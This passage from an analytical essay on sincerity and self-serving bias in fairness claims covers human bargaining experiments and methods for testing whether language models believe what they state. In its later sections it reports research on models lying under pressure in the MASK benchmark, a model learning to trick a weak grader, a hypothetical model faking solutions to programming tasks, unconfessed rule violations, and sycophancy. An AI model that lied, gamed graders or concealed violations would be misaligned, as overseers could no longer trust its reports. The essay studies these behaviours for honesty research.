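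Almost a quarter of the unfair dictators said they doubted that their counterpart existed. Someone with that doubt can take everything without feeling unfair, then divide the strangers' money evenly because doing so costs them nothing. Konow's measure would class that person as knowingly selfish. When he left the doubters out, the share of unfairness due to self-deception rose from 57% to 71%. But it's unclear whether the doubters were honestly sceptical, had talked themselves into a convenient doubt, or were offering an excuse on the questionnaire. The calculation includes only about 17 unfair dictators, so including or excluding a few people changes the result a lot.

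### Does the second decision reveal a belief?

Konow's inference requires the dictators' belief to last from one decision to the next. If their view of what was fair moved back towards an even split once they had nothing to gain, the second decision would understate how far the belief had favoured them while they were taking the money. Konow argues that the belief is unlikely to change much, because psychologists have found that people who resolve a conflict of this kind by changing their minds tend to keep their new view. The dictators had also just written down their reasons.

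Those written reasons create the opposite problem. A dictator who has justified taking $7 may give the stranger $7 to look consistent to the experimenter, who knew who had made each decision. When a referee raised this possibility, Konow replied that about half of the unfair dictators repeated their first choice and the rest gave the stranger less. So a wish to look consistent did not govern everyone, but it may still explain some of the repeated choices. The arbitrary credits provide slightly better evidence against this explanation. Dictators with a higher credit gave more to a stranger with the same credit, by about 43 cents for each extra dollar credited, but the amounts they had taken for themselves showed no such pattern. If they had only been copying their first choice, the second should not have followed the credit more closely than the first did, although the estimate for the first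 choice is imprecise.

Amasino, Pace and van der Weele (2023), in *Self-serving Bias in Redistribution Choices*, repeated the design online with 600 dictators. They randomly chose half of them to be paid three times as much per correct answer as the other half. Each dictator made 20 decisions in which they had a stake and then 20 between other people. Dictators with the high rate gave the better-paid side 10 percentage points more than dictators with the low rate did when they had a stake, and 3.4 points more when they decided between other people. As in Konow's experiment, the bias persisted without a stake, here at about a third of its original size.

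Amasino and colleagues also asked people directly about fairness. Dictators with the high rate were more supportive of dividing money by what each side had earned, luck included, and less supportive of equal splits. These differences accounted for 42% of the bias in the decisions between other people. The rest may come from something other than beliefs about fairness, such as sympathy for people in the same position. The 42% figure is uncertain because the questions came after the decisions and carried no reward for honesty, so some people may have chosen answers that justified what they had already done. Still, it is a reason to treat the gift to a matching stranger as an imperfect measure of the share a dictator believes is fair.

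Asking people directly what is fair can also produce evidence of knowing selfishness. In *Accountability and the fairness bias in the context of joint production* (Becker, 2011), students in Jena studied a text, took a quiz on it and pooled their earnings in pairs. In some pairs, one student was randomly given higher pay per correct answer. Students who had the higher rate but had done worse than their partner took more than they themselves called fair, and Becker concludes that they knew they were acting selfishly. When the random advantage was a fixed bonus instead, students in the same position took close to what they called fair. The groups were small, at about a dozen decisions each, and a student who privately felt entitled to more may have named a modest share because it sounded better. The experiments together show both sincere bias and knowing selfishness, in proportions that depend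 on the situation and on how the researcher asks.

### From taking to claiming

Konow's dictators had nobody to persuade. They took money in private, and their counterparts could not object. A negotiator who makes a fairness claim is in a different position, which the model can describe if the claimed share *c* replaces the amount taken:

*V*(*c*) − φ(*c* − *f*) − ψ(*f* − *n*).

The selfish dictator is now a posturer, the self-deceptive dictator has conviction, and the mixed type does some of both, though the meanings of the terms have changed slightly.

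A dictator who takes 70 gets 70, but a negotiator who claims 70 may not, so *V*(*c*) stands for the negotiator's expected gain from making the claim. *V* rises as long as higher claims draw better offers from the other side, and falls once they are more likely to end in impasse. If the other side ignores fairness claims, *V* is flat, and under this formula the negotiator has no reason to overstate or to develop a biased belief.

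The discomfort φ now comes from saying something one doesn't believe. Many people regard exaggeration as a normal part of bargaining and may feel little discomfort about it, even if they would never secretly take more than their share. Others may mind lying more than taking too much. Konow's 57% therefore can't be used to estimate how much of the average fairness claim is sincere.

The third term keeps its meaning, but its size may change. Negotiators have to look for arguments for their own side anyway, so they may arrive at a convenient belief more easily than a dictator, who has no case to make.

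With the illustrative costs above, and one extra unit of money for each extra unit claimed, the formula gives a claim of 70, a belief of 62 and a neutral share of 50, as in the running example. If the other side conceded only half a unit for each unit claimed, the claim would be 60 and the belief 56, so overstatement would fall from 8 to 4 and bias from 12 to 6. A pure posturer's private answer stays the same when the stakes change, but the private answer of someone who both postures and deceives themselves moves with the claim. A private answer that shifts with the stakes is therefore compatible with posturing, as long as it shifts less than the public one.

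### Is a useful belief still sincere?

In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The organisers randomly assigned each debater to support or oppose a motion, such as one regretting the European Union's introduction of free movement, and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate, the researchers asked the debaters for private estimates and rewarded accuracy.

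Debaters thought a factual statement about 7 percentage points more likely to be true if it helped their side. They were also about 6 points more confident than their opponents that teams arguing their side in other rooms would win. Sides were assigned at random, so the assignment must have caused these differences. After an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, the gaps were still about 5 and 8 points respectively, and most of the gap in factual beliefs remained the next day.

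The debaters appear to have believed their answers. They gave them to the researchers rather than to the people they had to persuade, and a wrong answer could cost them money. Someone who was only pretending to believe in their side would have answered without the bias to earn more. The researchers found no clear reduction in the bias when they raised the prize from 5 to 50 euros for some questions. Schwardmann and colleagues also compared the debaters with the tournament's judges, who answered the same questions without having a side, and found that the bias cost debaters about 2 euros in expected winnings on each 50-euro question.

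But the debaters acquired these beliefs because they had a case to win, and the beliefs may even have helped. The psychologist William von Hippel and the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers have proposed that people deceive themselves to deceive others better, since people who believe what they say show fewer signs of strain. Imperfect Cognitions' *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes an experiment that supports this. People who learned they could earn money by persuading others became more confident about their own test results, as measured by their bets, and greater confidence made people more persuasive. In the tournaments, debaters whose beliefs already suited their assigned side scored slightly higher, although that evidence is weak.

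The debaters apparently held these beliefs, which is all the provisional definition of sincerity requires, even though such beliefs serve the same purpose as posturing and can mislead the listener just as much. The origin of a belief matters for other judgments. It gives the listener a reason to discount the claim, since the speaker would probably have believed the opposite on the other side. It can also make the speaker blameworthy. A negotiator who avoids the other side's evidence because reading it would weaken their confidence may be sincere and still be at fault, though for carelessness or evasion rather than lying.

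This defence works only if the belief resists change to some degree. If ψ were zero, a speaker could change their mind freely, so the believed share would equal whatever share was most useful to claim, and overstatement would always be zero. Calling such a speaker sincere would be meaningless, because their belief would simply be whatever they claimed. The debaters' beliefs moved several points on a 100-point scale and then largely stayed there, as a real belief under pressure might.

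Most people in this position can't detect the problem by examining their own honesty. The tournament judges predicted that debaters would persuade themselves. The dictators in Amasino and colleagues' experiment also expected people with the higher pay rate to prefer fairness rules that suited them, and overestimated the effect, but those who expected more bias in others were no less biased themselves.

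The debating study is mostly about facts and the strength of a case, and its evidence on values is weaker. Schwardmann and colleagues asked debaters to divide money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. The two sides' choices did not reliably differ before the debate and differed only slightly afterwards. Evidence that a role changes what people call *fair* has to come from bargaining experiments.

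### What conviction costs

In Thompson and Loewenstein's second experiment, 90 pairs played a teachers' union and a school board. Both sides could see what every salary and every day of strike would cost each of them. Among pairs asked before bargaining, the two sides' ideas of a fair salary differed by $355 on average, and pairs that were further apart had longer strikes (a correlation of 0.50). Among pairs asked afterwards, the difference was $170 and had almost no connection with the length of the strike (0.07). Bargaining may have moderated people's beliefs, or they may have adjusted their idea of fairness to the salary they ended up with.

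Selective memory may help sustain such a belief. Participants who had read background facts about the dispute recalled an average of 4.2 facts favouring their own side and 3.5 favouring the other, and those who recalled more for their own side tended to name a fair salary that was more favourable to it. Thompson and Loewenstein had checked beforehand that readers without a role found these facts balanced. Even so, union players who read them named a fair salary about $150 higher than union players who didn't, so the information strengthened their conviction without making it more accurate.

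Thompson and Loewenstein's first experiment, in which students played a union and a steel company, shows what this conviction can cost. Suppose a union player comes to believe that a wage ten cents higher is fair, and that the correlation with strike length reflects cause and effect. A strike of average length would last about 1.4 days longer, which would cost the union roughly $178,000. If the two sides split the difference, the wage would rise by five cents and the union would gain $200,000, leaving it only about $22,000 better off. If the company player's idea of a fair wage fell by ten cents instead, the company would save $250,000 on wages but lose about $466,000 to the longer strike.

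## Stated beliefs when accuracy is rewarded

Thompson and Loewenstein's students had nothing to gain from either lying or being honest when they wrote down a fair wage. An experimenter can give people a reason to be honest by paying for accurate answers, as Schwardmann and colleagues did with their debaters. Exaggerating in private then costs money, so posturing should disappear from the private answers, while sincere bias should remain.

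### How a scoring rule pays for honesty

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a payment. Economists call the rule proper if people maximise their expected payment by stating the probability they believe. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a quadratic rule in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Someone who gives an event the probability *p* scores 1 − (1 − *p*)² if it happens and 1 − *p*² if it doesn't.

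Suppose an arbitrator will divide the 100 from the joint sale, and an experimenter asks one agent how likely its side is to get at least 60. The agent believes the probability is 70%.

| Answer | Score if it gets 60 or more | Score if it gets less | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

Exaggerating to 90% raises the agent's score by 0.08 if the award is high and lowers it by 0.32 if the award is low. In general, someone who believes the probability is *q* but answers *p* has an expected score of 1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)². Only the last term depends on the answer, and it is zero when the answer is honest (*p* = *q*).

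Now suppose the agent believes the probability is 90%, although arbitrators in such cases award its side 60 or more only half the time. It will answer 90% and expect to score 0.91, but it will average 0.59. An answer of 50% would have averaged 0.75. The bias lowers the agent's score, but the reward doesn't remove the bias because the agent doesn't know it has one.

This assumes that the answer has no other use. If the other side might see it, a posturer who believes 70% can report 90% and lower its expected score by only 0.04, or 40 cents if a perfect score is worth $10. A better deal could easily be worth more, so keeping the answer private matters at least as much as the size of the reward.

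Attitudes to risk can also distort the answer. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains that the quadratic rule is not proper for people who dislike risk, since they can make their payment more predictable by moving their answer towards 50%. For example, if someone's satisfaction grows with the square root of the money and they think an event is 70% likely, their best answer is about 65%. An experimenter who knew how their satisfaction grows with money could correct for this by paying the square of the score.

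*Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) describes another remedy, which is to reward people with chances of winning a single prize. A computer draws a random percentage. If the draw is higher than the probability the person gave for an event, they win the prize with the probability drawn. Otherwise they win if the event happens. If someone believes 70% but answers 90%, a draw of 80% leaves them with what they think is a 70% chance of winning, when an honest answer would have given them an 80% chance. Since they end up with either the prize or nothing, disliking risk gives them no reason to misreport their belief.

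### Guessing what a judge awarded

An experimenter who pays for accurate answers needs something to check them against. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their co-authors used a judge's decision. Their 1997 study, in which listing the weaknesses of one's own case made settlement more likely, had 49 pairs of business students. One member of each pair played a plaintiff suing the other for $100,000 over a collision between a motorcycle and a car.

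Both students read the same 27 pages of testimony and background. A judge had read them too and awarded the plaintiff $30,560, but the students did not know the figure. They had 30 minutes to settle, and each paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes that passed without agreement. If they did not settle, the plaintiff received the judge's award.

Before bargaining, each student guessed the award and said what settlement they considered fair. Students earned money or points towards a course grade if their guess was close to the real award. Even so, in the 26 pairs that bargained without first listing weaknesses, plaintiffs' guesses averaged $21,783 higher than defendants'. Across all 49 pairs, the gap averaged $6,562 in the 39 that settled and $41,800 in the 10 that did not.

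The gap is hard to explain as posturing, because an exaggerated guess made the student less likely to win the reward. A plaintiff who disliked risk might even have guessed low on purpose, to win the reward if the judge's award was disappointing, which would have narrowed the gap. The students also could not bargain to make their guesses come true, because the judge had already ruled. In other designs, a reward for accuracy can lead people to change the outcome they are guessing. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* shows that an experimenter cannot reward people for honestly reporting their chance of scoring above some threshold without also changing how they approach the task.

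The effect of listing weaknesses also suggests that students believed their claims. In the 23 pairs that listed them, the average gap was only $4,676. Students who knew how weak their case was and were only exaggerating should have learned little from writing the weaknesses down. The instructions did warn plaintiffs that awards are often lower than they expect, and defendants that awards are often higher, so some students may have adjusted their guesses accordingly. But in earlier experiments, telling people about the bias reduced neither the bias nor the number of impasses, and people expected the bias in their opponent while thinking themselves immune.

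The comparison between settled and unsettled pairs is weaker evidence about what causes impasse. Going by the settlement rates, nine of the ten pairs that failed to settle had not listed weaknesses, so the comparison partly repeats the difference between pairs that listed weaknesses and pairs that did not. An earlier experiment, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), addressed causation by having some people judge the case before they knew which side they would take. Babcock and colleagues conclude from it that the bias causes impasse.

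These results do not establish what the students sincerely thought was fair, because only their guesses about the judge's award carried a reward. A plaintiff may think $50,000 is fair and still expect a stingy judge to award $30,000. The guess also affects bargaining for reasons unrelated to fairness, since a plaintiff who expects $50,000 in court has a financial reason to turn down $30,000 near the deadline. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019) repeated the design in a laboratory. Replication can test how stable the original results are, but it does not supply a correct answer to the question about fairness.

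### What can stand in for a correct answer

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that proper scoring rules take the true outcome as an input. A fairness claim has no such outcome, because no later event proves whether 70 was the fair share. Konow avoided the problem by inferring dictators' beliefs from how they divided strangers' money. An experimenter who wants to reward an answer directly has to score it against something other than a true outcome.

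A judge's ruling is the simplest benchmark because it is a definite number that the negotiators cannot influence. But people paid to match it are forecasting one person's decision, and their forecasts may also depend on their beliefs about the law or about how generous judges are.

In 2013, Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber introduced a method that comes closer to measuring beliefs about fairness. Participants rate how socially appropriate an action is and are paid if their rating matches the most common one in their group. They therefore have a reason to report what they think most others will answer. This measures beliefs about a shared norm, and someone who thinks the norm is wrong earns more by not saying so.

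The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, is meant to reward people for giving their own opinions. Everyone gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) give the scoring formula in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. Its main term is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's actual frequency to its average predicted frequency, so an answer scores higher when it is more common than people predicted. Another term rewards accurate predictions.

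Suppose a large group considers whether 70 is fair for a firm that supplied 70% of the parts. Forty percent answer yes, but on average the group predicted that 25% would. A yes scores ln(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47, and a no scores ln(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22, so yes scores higher even though most people answered no.

Honest answers earn the most under this rule because people can infer something about others' opinions from their own. Someone who thinks 70 is fair should expect more people to call it fair than someone who thinks it unfair would. They should therefore expect the group to underestimate how common their view is, so reporting that view is their best choice. The argument assumes a large group whose members start with the same general beliefs about what people think and mostly answer honestly. Everyone would earn just as much if they all reported the opposite of their opinions.

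These methods can get three different answers from the same negotiator. Suppose the agent in the joint sale believes 62 is fair, expects an arbitrator to award 55, and expects most people to call 50 fair. It should answer 55 if paid to match the arbitrator and 50 if paid to match other people. Only the truth serum is designed to elicit the agent's own belief, 62, and it depends on the strongest assumptions.

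### Private answers without a reward

Unrewarded answers can be informative too. Gächter and Riedl (2003), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, had 45 pairs of students in Vienna take a general-knowledge quiz. The better scorer in each pair earned a claim to 1,660 points, worth real money, and the other a claim to 830. In all but one pair, a roll of the dice then cut the total to 2,050 points, too little to cover both claims. The students had 15 minutes to agree on a new split, or both would get nothing. Winning the quiz gave no extra bargaining power, since either student could block a deal.

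Just before bargaining, each student stated what a neutral arbitrator would consider a fair division. They received no payment for this answer, and no other participant would see it. They already knew who had won the quiz, so these are believed shares, like those of Thompson and Loewenstein's students. On average, winners named 64.0% for the winner and losers named 61.6%. The difference is small and statistically weak, and both figures are close to the two-thirds that the original claims would imply.

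The private answers show how far bargaining tactics departed from beliefs. Winners who made the first offer thought 66.7% was fair for themselves but asked for 71.6%, 4.9 percentage points more. Losers who made the first offer thought the winner should get 61.1% but offered only 52.4%, a difference that Gächter and Riedl put at 8.8 points. An offer isn't a claim that the offer is fair, so these gaps aren't quite overstatement, but they do suggest that people who ask for more than they believe fair will admit it when the answer is private.

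The answers also predicted how quickly pairs agreed and how they split the total. Pairs with compatible fairness views took 435 seconds to agree on average, against 737 seconds for pairs whose views of a fair share added up to more than the total. Winners who privately considered a larger share fair tended to receive more in the final agreement (a correlation of 0.55). Losers' answers were less correlated with the final split (0.31).

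Students attached messages about fairness or entitlement to 70 of their proposals. Losers sent 28 of these messages, and in 13 they argued that the winner should get more because of the quiz. They usually suggested a smaller share for the winner than winners wanted, so they may have been making a concession sound principled. But someone who was posturing would be unlikely to choose a principle that favours the other side when they could have argued for an equal split.

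Another 22 pairs answered the same question before taking the quiz. Their answers did not reliably predict any aspect of the bargaining, although their agreements were similar on average to the first group's. Gächter and Riedl suggest that people become committed to a view of fairness once they know their own position. The second group was only half as large, however, which makes the contrast less clear. Losers' answers had almost the same correlation with the final split in both groups (0.31 and 0.32), but it was statistically reliable only in the larger one. The clear difference was among winners, for whom the correlation was 0.55 in the larger group and −0.29 in the smaller one.

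Having just written down their answers may also have led the students to bargain in line with them. A person cannot forget having answered the question, but an experimenter can avoid this effect in a language model by copying its conversation, asking the question only in the copy and letting the original continue.

### A reward promised in a prompt

Researchers sometimes try to motivate a language model by promising it points or money. The promise is only text in the model's context. The model never receives anything, and the promise doesn't carry over to its next conversation. The promise may still affect the model's answers, because people in its training text take more care when something is at stake or because the model treats the promise as an instruction to be careful.

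*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested a promise of this kind. Three models predicted whether six other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. They made 5,400 predictions without betting and another 5,400 while betting a fictional currency called LLMCoin on each one. In the betting condition, they started with a million coins and were told to finish with as many as possible.

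The models were right 81.5% of the time when betting and 79.1% when not, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.089). Over four rounds, accuracy improved by 12.0 percentage points with betting and 2.9 points without it. But the betting models started 4.1 points lower and also received a running account of their gains and losses, so the promise of wealth may not have caused the faster improvement.

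The size of the bets was more informative. The models were right in 98.8% of the 170 bets of at least 40,000 coins and in 73.9% of the 871 bets of 1,000 coins or fewer. Bet size seems to reflect confidence, although the betting rules, unlike a proper scoring rule, did not reward models for reporting their degree of confidence accurately. Each bet won or lost its full amount at even odds, so a model that only maximized expected wealth would have bet the maximum on its few surest predictions and almost nothing on the rest. The models probably varied their bets more because of what they had learned about how people bet than because of the incentive.

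Promising an agent LLMCoin for an honest fairness answer in a negotiation would have the same weakness. If its private answer fell from 70 to 50, the agent might have stopped posturing, or it might have taken the promise as a hint that the experimenter wanted a lower number.

### Do stated beliefs match decisions?

Researchers can also leave rewards aside and check whether a model acts on the belief it states. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. For each patient, the model read a description and estimated the probability of an illness. In a separate context, it read the same description and chose whether to diagnose the illness, rule it out or decline to decide.

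If the stated probability reflects all the information the model has about the patient's condition, its decision should not help predict that condition any further. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses the disease more often in those who turn out to have it. Its decisions must then draw on information that its stated probabilities leave out.

Yamin and colleagues found signs of this in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. For Llama, using the decision as well as the stated probability to predict the true condition reduced the error by 15% on average. For the other three configurations the reduction was 5% to 6%, though for two of them the results were also consistent with no reduction. A second test checked whether models became more likely to diagnose an illness as they gave it a higher probability. They clearly did in nine combinations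 and clearly didn't in one. So for the stronger models, the stated probability was an imperfect but useful guide to their decisions.

The researchers also told the models that their answers would be scored by squared error. This changed GPT-5's and DeepSeek's answers about as much as repeating the question did, and changed Llama's considerably more. A model that had been hiding its real estimate and responded to incentives as people do should have changed its answer. The small changes in GPT-5's and DeepSeek's answers could therefore mean that they weren't hiding their estimates, but could equally mean that an announced score does not motivate a model. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport and still pass their tests.

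Sun and colleagues measured how much loss results from a mismatch between models' beliefs and decisions. They gave models tables of past cases and asked for the probability of an outcome in a new case. Separately, they asked for decisions with different penalties for false alarms and missed cases. Because they had constructed the cases, they knew the correct probability and could divide the loss from bad decisions into a part due to inaccurate stated beliefs and a part due to decisions that did not follow from those beliefs.

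In the hardest cases, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning lost 0.021 on a scale where 1 is the worst possible result, and 0.017 of that came from inaccurate beliefs. Qwen 3.6 without reasoning lost 0.093, and 0.061 of that came from decisions that did not match its stated beliefs. So a stated belief is better evidence about some models than others, and the amount of reasoning also matters. The prompts in this experiment gave the quadratic formula and told the models that honesty would maximise their score, but Sun and colleagues do not assume that the answers were the models' true beliefs.

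### Rewards that change the model

A reward in training changes the model itself, while a promise of reward does not. This makes training effective, but it also makes a change in the model's answers harder to interpret than a change in a person's. A student offered $10 for a good guess has the same belief before and after hearing about the prize, so a different guess afterward suggests that the first was insincere. Training rewards better answers whatever made the earlier ones wrong, so it can correct a biased judgment as well as a dishonest report. If a negotiator's private answer fell from 70 to 50 during training, the fall alone would not show whether its judgment or its honesty had changed.

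Training can also improve what a model states without much effect on what it does. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to forecast severe hail, rewarding it with 1 minus the squared difference between its stated probability and the correct one. The loss due to inaccurate beliefs fell by 0.125. But when the model decided in a separate conversation whether to issue a warning, its total loss fell by only 0.024, compared with 0.111 when it could see its own forecast while deciding. Rewarding the decisions directly cut the total loss by 0.184 in separate conversations but barely improved the forecasts. A negotiator that had learned to state a reasonable fair share might likewise keep demanding 70.

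Both rewards relied on a known correct probability. Mytsyk and colleagues instead used the Bayesian truth serum to train models without correct answers. They wanted to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to adopt whatever opinion the user expresses. For each true-or-false question, the model produced 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how often people would answer "true". The training rewarded answers that were more common among the 64 responses than predicted.

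With a small model called SmolLM3-3B, the truth serum reduced the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion from 23% to 4%. It also raised accuracy when the user stated an opinion from 80% to 93%. Training on the correct answers reduced the share of changed answers to about 5%, so the truth serum did about as well without using the correct answers. But on three of the five models tested, the truth serum made little difference to how often answers changed.

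The truth serum also may not have worked for the reason its theory gives. When the researchers rewarded only the predictions, which by itself creates no incentive to choose one answer over another, sycophancy still fell by 14 percentage points, compared with 19 for the full reward. They suggest the prompt may have contributed, since they told the model in it that surprisingly common answers would earn a reward.

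This method needs no answer key, so it could in principle reward answers about fairness. Because all 64 responses would come from one model in one role, they would share any bias the role produces, and the reward would favour reporting the biased view honestly. That would suit measuring the believed share. But the method needs some disagreement among the responses. If all 64 called 70 fair and confidently predicted that the others would too, they would all earn zero and the model would learn nothing.

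OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report on its own conduct. The model first gave its normal answer and then, on request, a "confession" that listed the instructions the answer should have followed, assessed whether it had followed them and mentioned any doubts. A separate reward depended only on the confession's honesty. Admitting a violation could not lower the reward for the original answer, so the model had no reason to keep up a deception.

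Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This percentage is out of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the second reward, which is given for the confession. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, so it gets more reward by cheating. If it then lies in its confession, it might again have a 50% chance of fooling the grader. But it can instead point to the exact line where it cheated, which the grader can easily check. If that succeeds more than half the time, the model gets more reward by confessing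 than by lying. In one experiment, the model learned to trick a weak grader about the number of words in its sentences, while its confessions to the same grader became more accurate.

A negotiator trained this way might admit that it had called 70 fair only to get a better price. The method would be much less likely to expose a biased agent, because that agent would see nothing to confess. Barak and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their tests, where the model failed to confess more often when it had been confused than when it had broken the rules on purpose. Honesty is also harder to reward in fairness claims, because a grader can count the words in a sentence but has no comparable way to check the confession "I thought 50 was fair".

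### An experiment on fairness beliefs

None of these studies tests what a model believes about fairness. They cover mathematics questions, diagnoses, weather, factual statements and compliance with instructions. An experiment on fairness would have to combine several of their methods without training the model on the answers the experiment was meant to reveal.

Researchers could start with a few hundred disputes like the joint sale and have the model negotiate each one twice, once for each firm. After the model makes a fairness claim, they would copy the conversation. In one copy, they would ask the model what share it considers fair for its side and tell it that the other agent will not see the answer. In other copies, they would present final offers from 30 to 70 and record which ones it accepts. The original negotiation would continue undisturbed.

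They would then train a second version of the model while it bargains for one side, using a quadratic reward for accurate private answers about facts such as its firm's costs or the chance of a late delivery. These questions have correct answers, and a negotiator often has a motive to distort them. The training would include no questions about fairness. A third version would learn to answer the same factual questions without representing anyone, to separate the effect of being honest in a role from the effect of knowing more about costs and deliveries.

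Suppose the original model claims 70 both in public and in private. If the private answer drops to 50 only in the version that learned to be accurate while taking a side, the original private answer was probably posturing carried over from the public claim. The case for posturing would be stronger if the original model also accepted offers that a negotiator who believed in 70 would refuse. If all three versions answer 70 and reject low offers that they accept in disputes where they name a smaller fair share, conviction is the better explanation. For these comparisons to be valid, the instructions, including any walkaway threshold, would have to be the same throughout.

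If the model's private answer stayed at 70 but the offers it accepted bore no relation to that answer, the result would be harder to interpret. Honesty about costs may not carry over to fairness, or the model may have no settled view of fairness for the training to reveal.

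## The same model asked as a neutral judge

Nobody can look up the fair division of the joint sale, but an experimenter can test whether the model that claimed 70 for its firm would still call that figure fair as a neutral judge. The experimenter gives the same model the same facts, without assigning it a side, and asks what division would be fair. If it answers 50, something about representing the firm has moved its figure by 20.

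People can only approximate this test, because someone who has argued for one firm can't choose to forget which firm it was. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) cites research in which people misjudged what they would have thought without a piece of information, even when they had an incentive to ignore it. Studies of people therefore recruit separate judges and compare group averages. With a language model, the experimenter can start a new conversation that includes nothing from the negotiation and compare two answers to the same dispute from one trained model, though it is debatable whether both come from the same speaker.

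### Two places to ask the question

In a fresh context, the model is like the people in Konow's experiment who received a fixed fee to divide two strangers' earnings. It has no client and no earlier statements to defend, so its answer is an estimate of the neutral share, *n*.

The experimenter can also copy the negotiation just after the model has claimed 70 and, in the copy, ask the model about strangers. Two other companies have shared a sale, one of them supplied 70% of the parts, and the model has to say what each should get. This resembles the second decision of Konow's dictators, who divided strangers' money after their own. The model's instructions and arguments are still in its context, but its client gains nothing from the answer, so the answer estimates the believed share, *f*. In the running example, the model would answer 50 in the fresh context and 62 in the copy.

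Christian and Mazor's results suggest that a simpler method, staying in the negotiation and asking the model what it would call fair if it had no side, doesn't work. They gave GPT-4.1 a set of 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. They measured each answer in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". Adding race and gender moved the answers by 3.85 logits on average. When they told the model to answer as if it didn't know these details, its answers were 9.24 logits away from the ones it gave without them. When they showed it a censored version of the case and told it to consider only that version, the measurable favouritism between groups disappeared, but individual answers were still 7.25 logits away from the ones it gave without the details.

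Telling a model to be neutral may not stop it from favouring itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT and Gemini models favoured themselves over a rival model, and that adding the words "neutral and unbiased" to their instructions did little to change this.

| Question | Context | Estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What division is fair between firms A and B? | Fresh, no role | Neutral share, *n* | The wording may favour one side |
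| What division is fair between two strangers in matching positions? | Copy of the negotiation | Believed share, *f* | The model may recognise its own case and repeat itself |
| What share is fair for your side, if the other agent won't see your answer? | Copy of the negotiation | Believed share, *f* | The model may still be arguing for its client |
| What would you call fair if you had no side? | Copy of the negotiation | Neither, reliably | Imagined neutrality differs from real neutrality |

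### Why the neutral answer is not enough

An experimenter who uses only the fresh context learns *c* − *n*, the sum of the overstatement and the bias. In the joint sale, that sum is 20 whether the negotiator is posturing, sincerely convinced, or some of both.

Croson and Konow (2009), in *Social Preferences and Moral Biases*, deliberately use this combined quantity. They note that dictators give away about 30% of their money on average. If an impartial spectator would give away half, self-interest accounts for the difference of 20 percentage points, which they call a moral bias. Because this difference combines sincere bias with knowing selfishness, it cannot show that anyone was insincere.

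### A lie test built for facts

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), the best-known honesty test for language models, also compares a statement made under pressure with an answer given without pressure. It defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and intends someone else to accept as true. Each of its 1,500 test cases is built around a factual question, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

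For each case, the model first answers a pressure prompt, which gives it a reason to say something false, such as a request for a press statement that the truth would spoil. The experimenters then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. Another language model translates all the answers into values of the proposition. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and an answer under pressure that contradicts them counts as a lie. Evasive answers and cases with inconsistent neutral answers do not count as lies. Ren and colleagues do not check separately for an intention to mislead, but they tried to build one into the situations themselves.

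Among ten well-known models from early 2025, lie rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. These rates are now out of date. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports a rerun on 12 newer models, in which GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high for honesty.

The method works for facts because the poverty rate is the same whoever asks about it. A model that gives the right figure in five neutral conversations and a wrong one in a press statement very probably had the right figure available. Pressure can change factual beliefs too, but having to argue an assigned side changed the debaters' beliefs by only a few points. Ren and colleagues also left out prompts that offer new evidence, since these might change the model's belief instead of tempting it to lie.

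In a negotiation, having a side creates both the pressure and the bias, so asking the model as a neutral judge removes the pressure but also removes whatever made 62 seem fair. A MASK-style comparison would therefore classify the negotiator who is convinced of 70 as lying, because its neutral answer is 50. It would also classify as honest an agent that believes 62 is fair but says 50 is fair to get a quick deal, because that claim matches its neutral answer. Ren and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding questions whose answers are subjective or widely debated, which rules out most fairness claims.

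They also ran a check that comes closer to measuring a believed share. After GPT-4o answered a pressure prompt, they sent a message in the same conversation meant to lift the pressure and asked whether the answer had been true. The replies agreed with the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of the cases where the model had clearly lied or clearly been honest. A negotiation test could use a similar follow-up, but it should not invite the model to step out of its role, because that would also remove the stake. The follow-up could instead say "The other agent will not see this," which removes the audience while the model still has a client to represent.

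### What a side does to the answer

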